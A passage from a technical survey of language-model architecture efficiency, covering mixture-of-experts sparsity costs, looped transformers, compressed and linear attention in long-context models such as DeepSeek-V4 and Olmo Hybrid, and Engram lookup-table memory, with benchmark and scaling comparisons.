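At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K2 takes up about 2.1 terabytes of memory, which would require at least 12 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A dense model with the same compute per token would take up 65 gigabytes and fit on one.

Serving many users at once also saves less than with a dense model, because different tokens use different experts. For a single token, the chips have to read only 8 of Kimi K2's 384 experts in each layer. If 100 tokens were each sent to 8 random experts, the chips would have to read about 88% of the experts in each layer, and so most of the model.

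Because the experts sit on different chips, data has to move between chips. If an operator spreads Kimi K3 over 32 chips, each chip holds 28 of the 896 experts in a layer. At every layer with experts, the system has to send each token's vector to the chips that hold its selected experts and collect the results. Kimi K3 first compresses the vector to half its width, which leaves less data to send and makes the experts smaller. Each expert also receives few tokens, about 146 from a group of 8,192, and chips are less efficient at many small matrix multiplications than at one large one.

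In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) of Amazon estimated how these overheads affect which design is best. They trained about 150 mixtures of experts and, like the Ling team, found that loss at a fixed number of FLOP kept falling as the share of inactive parameters rose. They then modeled running time on 512 chips and found that the sparsest design would take 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one, and that splitting experts very finely would multiply the time by up to 2.66.

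When Sarkar and colleagues fixed the number of chips and days instead of the number of FLOP, the sparsest design was no longer the best. In their model, the best design for 256 chips and 20 days left 95.6% of the parameters inactive for each token. That is still very sparse, and close to the 96.3% for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

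They also carried out four real training runs, the largest with 250 billion parameters. One model, with very small experts and 5.6 billion active parameters, had a lower loss per FLOP than the largest model for much of the run. But the largest model used the chips about 1.2 times as efficiently, and it pulled ahead much sooner when the comparison was by hardware time instead of FLOPs. Sparsity reduced efficiency less than the researchers had predicted. They expected the largest model to use the chips 60% as efficiently as the best of the four, and the measured figure was 84%.

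These drawbacks reduce the advantage of mixtures of experts but are unlikely to remove it. Dividing the Ling team's sevenfold gain by the full penalty of 1.70 leaves a gain of about fourfold. This figure is rough because the penalty is relative to a less sparse mixture of experts, and a dense model would use the chips even better.

### Passing a token through the same layers again

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers more than once. In the common layout, a token passes once through a few opening layers, then several times through the same block of layers, and then once through a few final layers that predict the next token. Each pass through the block takes the output of the previous pass as its input, after a small extra step mixes the output of the opening layers back in.

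The token's vector can therefore go through many processing steps before the model writes anything. Some steps that a reasoning model writes out could happen in these hidden vectors instead, which would save tokens but leave people less reasoning to read.

Looping saves parameters, but it does not by itself save computation. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compares an ordinary 20-layer transformer with a looped one that has two opening layers, a block of four layers that runs four times, and two closing layers. Both run 20 layers per token, so they need almost the same number of FLOP, but the looped model stores eight layers and has about 41% as many parameters. Adding passes to an existing design without shrinking the block saves no parameters and increases the compute per token.

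A looped model also needs a way to set the number of passes. The simplest is to fix it. Geiping and colleagues (2025) varied the number over a broad range while training their looped model, Huginn. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Ma, 2026) lets the model learn how often to use each number of passes, based on how well it predicts text. The aim is for the vector to settle, so that each further pass changes it less.

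A settled vector also saves memory. A looped model normally stores separate KV cache entries for each pass, but once the vector has settled, the entries from the final pass can replace the others. With a 1.6-billion-parameter model, Ma matched the average benchmark score of a model trained with a fixed number of passes while using a cache a third of the size.

The best number of passes also depends on the training budget. *Parcae* (2026) found that for a model with a fixed number of parameters, the best number of passes grows with training compute to the power of about 0.4, so ten times the compute means roughly 2.5 times as many passes. Adding passes when running the trained model also helped, but the benefit leveled off. These results compare looping with training a model of the same size on more text, which is a useful comparison for a developer with limited memory. A developer with memory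 to spare could spend the same compute on a larger model.

### Looped models at equal computation

Schwethelm and colleagues tested that alternative. They trained 116 models with budgets from about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The shared block ran one, two, four or eight times, and they made it shorter as the number of passes rose so that every model ran 20 layers. They then fitted a version of the usual formula for loss:

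L = E + A/(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^α + B/D^β

Here N₁ is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N₂ is the number in the shared block, and r is the number of passes. The exponent φ measures how much the repetition helps. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, while at 0 the extra passes would add nothing.

The estimate was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through a block are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 different blocks, but use as much compute as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. The compute-equivalent gain is about 0.6, so looping made training less efficient.

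At equal compute, the loss of the looped models was 0.03 to 0.06 higher with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. In one larger pair of models, trained with about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, the looped model used four passes and its loss was 0.061 higher, within the range for the smaller models. The gap did not appear to shrink with scale, at least up to that budget.

The exponent φ can change with the design. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers added hyperconnections, which carry two parallel versions of the vector from one pass to the next and mix them. With this change and two passes, the looped model matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. However, the ordinary model didn't get hyperconnections, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of looping a little.

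They also tried a common shortcut that skips the backward pass for the earlier loops, which cuts training compute per token by about 30%. Loss fell because the models could train on more text, but φ dropped to 0.38, meaning the loops themselves had become less useful. Judged by loss alone, the shortcut would have seemed to improve looping.

A model with a higher loss may still reason better. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models were worse than non-looped models at recalling facts but matched or outperformed them on reasoning tests. In their own experiments, the differences in mathematics and reasoning were too inconsistent to settle the question. Their models were small, and training on text that contained more reasoning might have given a clearer answer.

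### Small recursive puzzle solvers

Two small networks from 2025, neither of them a language model, attracted a lot of attention as examples of reasoning in hidden states. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters in two modules that run repeatedly, one updating more often than the other. The company reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

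ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, measured a score of 32% on a set that it does not publish, and then looked for the cause of the model's success. The hierarchy mattered little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well. An outer loop in which the model repeatedly revises its answer contributed more, especially when it was used during training. The model had also trained on the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, and training on those alone produced most of the score.

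The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published later that year, dropped the hierarchy and kept the repeated revision. It has about 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on the same kind of puzzle. Repetition can evidently replace many parameters in a narrow task. But these networks learned one family of puzzles at a time, so their scores don't show whether looping makes a general language model more efficient. General models have also improved greatly on such tests. Raschka (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the test.

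### Larger looped language models

Huginn and the Ouro models, also from 2025, scaled looping to about 3 billion parameters and training texts on the scale of a trillion tokens. They often matched much larger dense models. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that looping also multiplied the training compute, so these results mainly show that it saves memory.

A newer design has the same problem. The looped model in Bai's *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) passes stored attention records between loops. It beat an ordinary design, OLMo 3, in models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. With 700 million parameters, it needed 1.7 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss. But according to *MoLT(Mixture-of-Loops Transformer)* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for programmers, its training compute was about twice the baseline's. If that is right, the looped model used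 about 18% more compute to reach the same loss.

Developers can also combine looping with a mixture of experts, but this is hard to do well. He, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Looping Beyond Twice* that the benefit for large mixtures of experts is unclear at equal FLOP, and that most earlier work stopped at two loops because more loops helped little or did harm. They attribute this partly to the router, which tends to select the same experts on every pass, so the extra passes add computation without adding variety. They propose giving each pass its own router.

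Most large open models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and both Kimi models, now use mixtures of experts. Looping is still largely experimental, but at least one released open model uses it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model that fits on a laptop and runs its middle layers three times for every token. The company reports that the model beats every other open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on two benchmarks, and that it reaches answers in fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra is also rumored to be looped, which would make it by far the most capable looped model.

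Shorter answers could make looping worthwhile even if training takes more compute. If the looped layers make up half of a network, running them three times doubles the compute per token, so the model breaks even when it needs half as many tokens to solve a problem. Thinking Machines Lab's benchmark results do not show whether Inkling 2 Mini reaches that point, because they include no comparison with an ordinary model that had the same training data and total compute.

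## Can long inputs be made cheaper without losing information?

Mixtures of experts and looped models change how much computation a token needs by itself, but a model that reads a million tokens with ordinary attention uses most of its compute to compare tokens with one another. Its KV cache can also take up hundreds of gigabytes. Developers greatly reduce both compute and memory use by compressing old tokens and consulting only some of them, or by replacing most attention layers with a fixed-size memory. Both methods lose some detail. There is also good evidence that models with a fixed-size memory learn more from the same training compute, provided they keep some ordinary attention.

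### Why long texts are expensive

Each attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer scores each earlier token by multiplying the current token's query by the earlier token's key, and the values are the information it mixes in. The thousandth token requires about a thousand scores and the millionth about a million, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length, and a text twice as long requires four times as many scores.

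The KV cache holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens. A model might have 60 layers with 8 key-value heads each. Heads are attention computations that run in parallel. If each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token, at two bytes per number, one token takes up 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or about 246 KB. A million tokens take up about 246 GB, more than one Nvidia B200 chip can hold.

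The chips also have to read the whole cache to write each new token. At 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, that takes about 82 milliseconds. When the chips serve many users at once, they can read the model's parameters once for the whole group, but this doesn't reduce the cache reading much because each user has a different text and therefore a different cache.

The computation needed for each new token also grows with the length of the input. Suppose the same model has 64 query heads per layer, with groups of eight sharing a key-value head, and 50 billion active parameters. Attention then takes about 2 million FLOP per new token for each earlier token. The rest of the network takes about 100 billion FLOP per token, at two FLOP per active parameter. Attention therefore takes as much computation as the rest of the network at around 50,000 tokens, and 20 times as much at a million. It adds only about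 4% on average over a text of 4,000 tokens. Pretraining usually starts with texts of about that length, so more efficient attention mainly saves compute at inference.

A simple way to shrink the cache is to store less per token. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one vector of 576 numbers per token in each layer and expands it into keys and values when needed (*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, 2026). *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1's cache at 70,272 bytes per token, or 70 GB for a million tokens. This is much less than 246 GB, but the cache still grows with every token, and so does the number of comparisons.

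### Compressing old tokens and reading only some of them

DeepSeek went further with its V4 models, released in April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Both accept a million tokens. Nearly all their layers alternate between two kinds of attention, and both kinds store summaries of groups of tokens instead of a record of each one.

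Compressed Sparse Attention stores one entry for every four tokens, so a million tokens produce 250,000 entries. Each entry is a weighted average over its own four tokens and the four before them, so neighboring entries overlap. The model learns to compute the weights from the tokens.

A small component called the indexer then finds the entries relevant to the current token. It computes 64 short queries for the token. To score an entry, it multiplies each query by a short key stored with that entry, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest with weights that depend on the token. The main attention step uses only the entries with the highest scores, 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash. For V4-Pro, that is about 0.4% of the entries in a text of a million tokens.

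The indexer has to score every entry, so the total work still grows with the square of the length. But each score takes little computation. Based on the dimensions in the technical report, scoring an entry in V4-Pro takes about a sixteenth as many operations as the main attention step would need for it, and the indexer uses 4-bit numbers.

Heavily Compressed Attention stores one entry for every 128 tokens, or about 7,800 entries for a million tokens. That is few enough for each token to attend to all of them, so these layers need no indexer. Both kinds of layer also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby tokens tend to matter most and because a token can't use the summary of its own group, which would include later tokens.

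The two kinds of attention lose different information. Compressed Sparse Attention preserves more detail, but a layer can't use anything the indexer skips. Heavily Compressed Attention covers the whole text, but each vector represents roughly a paragraph, so exact wording is probably lost. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds that attention patterns differ between layers, so using one mechanism in all of them would waste capacity.

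At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOP and 7% of the cache. V3.2 was already efficient, since it also attended to only a selection of earlier tokens. V4's cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. The example model above uses that design, and its cache would shrink from 246 GB to about 5 GB. Almost a factor of two in this reduction comes from storing most of the numbers in one byte instead of two.

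DeepSeek converted operations at other precisions into 8-bit equivalents, so the FLOP figures aren't plain counts of operations. Part of V4-Flash's saving comes from its being a smaller network. V4-Pro's saving disappears on short texts. It has 49 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion for V3.2, so by the 2N rule it needs about a third more compute per token when there is little earlier text to attend to.

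DeepSeek tested how well V4 retrieves information from long inputs using MRCR, in which a model has to find one of several very similar requests in a long conversation and reproduce the answer to it. In the million-token test, V4-Pro scored 83.5, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 but behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. The order was the same on CorpusQA, which asks questions about a large collection of documents. Claude scored 71.7, V4-Pro 62.0 and Gemini 53.8. On the version of MRCR with eight similar requests, Hugging Face reports that V4-Pro scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and drops to 0.59 at a million.

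V4 clearly makes more mistakes on very long texts, but compression may not be the only cause, since models with full attention can also fail at such lengths. The cleanest test would compare V4-Pro with an otherwise identical model that uses full attention, but training one would be very expensive. DeepSeek instead compared V4 with V3.2. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5, all before the later stages of training. But V4 also had new training text and a different optimizer. These results show that a strong model can use long texts with much less computation, but not that the new attention makes a model more capable for the same training compute.

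V4 also changes the residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input vector. It carries four parallel versions of this vector and mixes them at every layer, much like the hyperconnections in the looped models above. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when many such layers were stacked. Its solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), keeps all the mixing weights at zero or above and makes each row and column of the mixing matrix add up to 1. The mixing can then average the four versions but can't amplify them. This change is meant to improve the model in general and has little to do with long texts.

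V4 does not contain Engram, a lookup memory developed at DeepSeek, although many secondary accounts say it does. The technical report mentions modules of this kind only as something to explore in future models.

### A memory of fixed size

An LSTM needs no growing cache because it carries forward a fixed-size summary. Several newer designs revive this idea, including state-space models such as Mamba and linear attention models. Their updates are simple enough for chips to process many tokens of training text in parallel, which LSTMs don't allow.

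In linear attention, the memory is a matrix S. For each token, the layer multiplies the value v by the key k to form a matrix, vkᵀ, and adds it to S. To read the memory, it multiplies S by the current query. If the query matches a stored key of length 1 and all the other keys are perpendicular to it, the result is exactly the value stored with that key. Reading and writing take the same amount of work at the tenth token as at the millionth.

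Plain addition never removes anything, so old and new values pile up. The gated delta rule corrects this:

Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁ + β(vₜ − αSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The factor α, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. The expression in parentheses is the difference between the new value and the value the faded memory returns for the same key. The layer writes a fraction β of that difference into the memory. It computes α and β from the current token.

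Suppose a text first gives the time of a meeting as 5 and later changes it to 7, with the same key both times. Plain linear attention would add the values and return 12. With α and β both at 1, the delta rule adds the difference of 2 to the stored 5 and returns 7. With β at 0.5, it would return 6. Each update is a small learning step, and a design called Titans extends this idea by replacing the matrix with a small neural network.

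Kimi Delta Attention, from Moonshot AI, uses a separate fading factor for each dimension of the key, so a layer can keep some kinds of content longer than others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that the method becomes the ordinary gated delta rule if all these factors are equal. Using separate factors seems to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that doing so lowered loss by about 0.02 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

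### Why a fixed memory forgets

No update rule can make a fixed-size memory recall arbitrarily many facts exactly. The keys in Olmo Hybrid (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) have 96 numbers each, and a matrix can return freely chosen values for at most 96 such keys. Any further key is a combination of those 96, so their values already determine what the matrix returns for it. Storing a different value for the new key changes the value returned for at least one of the others.

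Facts usually interfere with one another well before this limit, because real keys are seldom perpendicular. If two keys of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, correcting the value for one changes the value for the other by a tenth as much. A model has many heads and layers, so it can store far more than 96 facts in total, but its capacity stays the same as the text gets longer, whereas a KV cache grows with every token.

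A fixed-size memory also has to discard details before the model reaches the question. If a user pastes in a phone book and then asks for one number, a model with attention can look back at the right line, but a model with a fixed-size memory would need to have kept every number. Fixed-size memory works better for information that a text keeps updating, such as who is in the room or the current value of a variable.

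For this reason, current designs mix the two kinds of layer. A common pattern has three layers with a fixed memory followed by one with full attention, which can look up exact details. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) points out that keeping more full-attention layers preserves more of the ability to retrieve but takes more computing resources. The choice of which layers to keep also matters, because replacing a critical one can make the model noticeably worse.

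These hybrids reduce the memory needed for long texts by a roughly constant factor. Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention in most of its layers and multi-head latent attention in the rest, and *NVFP4-MLA* puts the model's cache at 27,648 bytes per token. The cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text, but more slowly. Storing it in 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, as that paper proposes, shrinks it by another factor of three. The table shows the cache size for one text of a million tokens, excluding Kimi K3's fixed memories, which take up some additional space.

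| Design | KV cache |
|---|---|
| Example model with 8 key-value heads in each of 60 layers, 16-bit | 246 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1, one compressed vector per token in every layer, 16-bit | 70 GB |
| Kimi K3, similar vectors in a minority of layers, 16-bit | 28 GB |
| Kimi K3 with 4-bit storage | 9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4, groups of tokens compressed together, mostly 8-bit | About 5 GB |

### Hybrids at equal training compute

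Moonshot AI tested its design against full attention before using it in Kimi K3. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two models with the same recipe. One was a hybrid mixture of experts with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The other was a full-attention model, with multi-head latent attention in every layer. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, it scored 51.0, compared with 47.2 for full attention and 47.9 for a hybrid with the ordinary gated delta rule.

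The hybrid also used up to 75% less KV cache and generated tokens up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. The study therefore found that the hybrid processed long texts more efficiently and was more capable with the same training. However, it doesn't express the gain in ability as a compute-equivalent gain, and the company was testing its own invention.

The best comparison from 2026 is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, two open models with about 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues kept the training text and most settings nearly the same and adjusted the hybrid's dimensions so it would train about as fast as Olmo 3. Over a run of about 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and therefore 35% fewer FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. On MMLU, an easier version of MMLU-Pro, it needed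 49% fewer tokens, a gain of almost 2.

Three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with the gated delta rule. They kept the remaining layers, which use full attention and account for nearly all of the cache in a long text. Based on the sizes they give for models with 8 key-value heads, the cache would be about 25% smaller at 32,000 tokens but only about 1% smaller at a million. This result is therefore evidence of greater ability at equal training compute, and it has little to do with reducing the resources that long texts require.

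The advantage was uneven at first. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid led Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but trailed it in code (17.1 to 19.6). After further training on selected text, the hybrid led in all five main groups of tests, though by less than a point in code. On tests that the developers had not used while designing Olmo 3, the hybrid outscored Olmo 3 by 6.5 points on MMLU-Pro and matched it on a coding test and a mathematics test.

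The hybrid was also better at using long texts. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, while Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But more than half of that difference came from a new way of handling token positions, since the hybrid scored 76.9 with the method that Olmo 3 used. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored slightly lower than Olmo 3 (92.8 versus 95.8).

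One pair of models can't show whether the gain changes with scale, so Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and models with only the gated delta rule at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They then fitted the usual formula for loss to each design. The exponents were too similar to tell apart. When they fixed the exponents at the same value, the coefficient B, which determines how much loss is due to limited text, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. Based on that term alone, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid to reach the same loss.

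Their projection for larger models is less certain. They predict that the hybrid needs 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. But at 10²² FLOP, the predicted difference in loss is 0.04 in the hybrid's favor, with an interval from 0.14 in its favor to 0.06 against it. A 1.5- to 2-fold gain at 7 billion parameters is well supported, but gains at larger sizes are extrapolated. The gain also depends on including some full attention, since models without any needed more text than transformers at 1 billion parameters.

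### Where the hybrid's advantage comes from

If hybrids do better because they track changing information better, the gain should appear only on some tokens. Li and Merrill (2026) tested this in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* by measuring the loss of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on each token of the same texts. The hybrid's loss was 0.038 lower on content words such as nouns and main verbs, and 0.024 lower on function words such as prepositions. The difference almost vanished on passages that repeated an earlier part of the text, where copying is enough to predict the next token.

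In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role or attribute. The transformer was better at producing the matching closing bracket, which attention can do by looking up the opening one. This fits the theory that attention is good at exact lookup and a fixed memory is good at following a changing situation.

There is also a mathematical argument for hybrids. Suppose a program sets five variables and then swaps their values many times. Under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow arbitrarily long sequences of swaps, because it would have to work through them in order and its layers allow only a fixed number of steps. A layer that updates its memory at every token can, if its updates can reverse the sign of stored content as well as erase it. Olmo Hybrid allows sign reversal, but Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 do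 not. Merrill and colleagues also prove that hybrids can solve some problems that neither kind of layer can alone, such as following a series of swaps and then using the result to look up an item in a list.

These proofs concern artificial tasks, and so far only a hypothesis links them to lower loss on ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that language contains many small tasks, and that a model whose design can express more of them learns more of them from the same text. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) is less favorable to hybrids. It examines a task in which the model has to apply a chain of functions in order, and finds that even exponentially many linear-attention layers add little to a few full-attention ones. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but they make it hard to predict from theory alone how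 much a hybrid will gain.

The design works in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. That gain also comes from a sparser mixture of experts, new connections between layers, and better training methods and data, so it doesn't show how much the design contributes.

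## Can a model look facts up instead of computing them?

A KV cache and a fixed-size memory store information from the current text. A model's knowledge from training is in its weights, and using it takes many layers of arithmetic, even for something as routine as a famous name. A lookup memory puts part of this knowledge in a large learned table and fetches it by address, which adds parameters but very little computation. The best-documented design, Engram, lowers loss at equal parameters and FLOP, but the compute-equivalent gain seems to be only about 1.1x. Other developers' experiments have not clearly reproduced its larger gains on reasoning tests. Several released models still use such tables, which have the advantage that they can be stored in cheap memory outside the AI chips.

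### Rebuilding a familiar name

DeepSeek and Peking University introduced Engram in January 2026. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that ordinary text is full of names and stock phrases whose meaning hardly changes between uses. A transformer cannot look these up directly, so it has to assemble their meaning from separate tokens every time.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment on the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". Ghandeharioun and colleagues had used a language model to translate the vector for the last token, "Wales", into words at successive layers. The translation described a country in the United Kingdom in the first two layers, a royal title by the fourth, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife by the fifth, and Diana herself only in the sixth. Cheng and colleagues argue that the early layers are in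 effect rebuilding an entry of a fixed table, and that a real table would free those layers for harder work.

### From three words to a table entry

Engram is a module that developers insert into a few layers of a transformer. Suppose the text contains "Princess of Wales", with one token per word, and the model has just reached "Wales".

Engram first merges equivalent tokens. Most models have separate tokens for "Princess" and "princess", and for the same word with and without a space in front. Engram gives all variants of a word the same number, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.

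It then takes the last two tokens, "of wales", and the last three, "princess of wales". With about 100,000 distinct tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three, far too many for each to have its own row. The module therefore uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the token numbers into a row number. Unrelated phrases are sometimes assigned the same row. Engram has eight hash functions for each phrase length, each with its own table, so another phrase may share one row with "princess of wales" but is very unlikely to share all eight.

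The module fetches the 16 rows and joins them into one long vector. Training adjusts the rows like any other parameters, so the rows for a common phrase come to contain information that helps the model predict the surrounding text.

The fetched vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs, so the last step checks it against the context. Two learned matrices turn it into a key **k** and a value **v**. The module compares the key with **h**, the current vector for "Wales", which attention in earlier layers has already mixed with information from the rest of the text:

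gate = σ(**h** · **k** / √d)

The module first rescales both vectors. Here d is the number of entries in each, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A score of 2 gives a gate of 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The module multiplies the value by the gate, lightly mixes in the results for a few earlier tokens, and adds the outcome to the vector for "Wales". If the text is about a pub called the Princess of Wales, the royal meaning fits badly, so the gate should be close to 0.

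The address covers only three tokens, so the model fetches the same rows for a text about Diana as for one about Catherine, a later Princess of Wales. It still has to use attention to determine which woman the text refers to.

The gates behave roughly as intended. Cheng and colleagues found high values at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gate in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model with Engram tables, as it answered a question about who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, a little-known novel by Anthony Burgess. The gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When they compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model named the wrong author.

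A table with a billion rows needs the same two matrix multiplications and the same gate as one with a million. Engram can therefore add parameters with almost no increase in FLOPs, as a mixture of experts does, but without a router.

### Dividing parameters between experts and a table

Adding a table to a model makes it bigger, and bigger models are usually better. To test whether a table is a good use of parameters, Cheng and colleagues fixed both the total number of parameters and the number active per token. The difference between the two is the spare capacity, which takes up memory but adds no FLOPs. Cheng and colleagues varied how they split it between experts and the table.

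They ran the test at two training budgets. At 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the models had 5.7 billion parameters, 568 million of them active. At 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, they had 9.9 billion, 993 million of them active. At both budgets, loss followed a U-shaped curve, with its minimum where the table received about 20–25% of the spare parameters. Even with about 60% of the spare parameters in the table, the models did about as well as those with experts only. A mixture did better than either extreme, so experts and tables evidently do partly different jobs.

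At the larger budget, the best division lowered loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Any estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from this 0.0139 reduction would be unreliable, because two budgets are too few to show how the experts-only model's loss falls with more compute.

A larger experiment in the same paper gives a better estimate of the gain. Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer plus two shared ones, and the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The model with the table reached the other's final loss of 1.63 after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000. Each step took about the same compute, so the table reduced the compute needed to reach that loss by a factor of about 1.09. The gain may be slightly larger, because a run planned to end at 46,000 steps would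 probably have lowered its learning rate sooner and finished with a lower loss.

This gain is small compared with those from the other architectural changes. Merrill and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.5 for their hybrid of attention and fixed-size memory. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, replacing a dense model with a mixture of experts that had the same number of active parameters lowered loss by 0.134. Moving some of the experts' parameters into a table lowered it by another 0.012.

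### Benchmark scores at 27 billion parameters

The benchmark results look more impressive than the loss. The table below also includes a third model, which has the same number of active parameters but a lookup table with 18.5 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only, 27B | With table, 27B | Larger table, 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
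| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| CCPM (classical Chinese poetry) | 79.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but its detailed results give 3.0. The 3.4 figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

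These results are odd for something described as a memory. At equal size, the score on obscure facts barely changed, while the score on difficult reasoning rose by 5 points. The largest gain was on matching lines of classical poetry, where a table of fixed phrases is obviously useful.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to the table replacing the work of several early layers, which leaves more layers for reasoning. When they converted the vectors from intermediate layers directly into predictions, the model with the table approached its final prediction at an earlier layer than the model without it. They also compared the two models' vectors layer by layer and found that the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the other.

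This is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. The layer-by-layer comparison used the last tokens of named entities, where a phrase table should help most, so the head start may be much smaller on other tokens. The comparison also doesn't show that the later layers use the extra steps to reason. BBH scores are erratic too. The Ling team's two models differed by 12 points on BBH despite almost equal loss, so a 5-point difference between single training runs could be partly luck.

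Cheng and colleagues give a similar explanation for long texts. If the table handles adjacent words, attention has more capacity for distant ones. They gave both models extra training on long texts, then tested them on finding several facts in a text of 32,000 tokens. The experts-only model scored 84.2 and the model with the table scored 97.0. The 46,000-step version also scored 97.0, although its pretraining loss was the same as the experts-only model's, so the improvement doesn't come from a generally better model. The gains were uneven, though. On a task with many similar entries, accuracy rose only from 88.0 to 89.3, and on question answering, a version of the model stopped at 41,000 steps did better than the fully trained one.

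### Where the facts are stored

With its table switched off, the finished 27-billion-parameter model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer. When Chen and colleagues did the same to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its PopQA score fell from 52.4 to 15.6.

The removal tests show where a trained model's facts are stored, but they can't show that the table gave these models most of their factual knowledge. During training, the rest of the network learns to rely on the table, so removing it later leaves gaps in knowledge that a model trained without a table wouldn't have. The experts-only model, which has no table, scored 19.2 on PopQA, almost the same as the model with one. This suggests that experts can store about as many facts as a table in the same number of parameters.

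### Other developers' results

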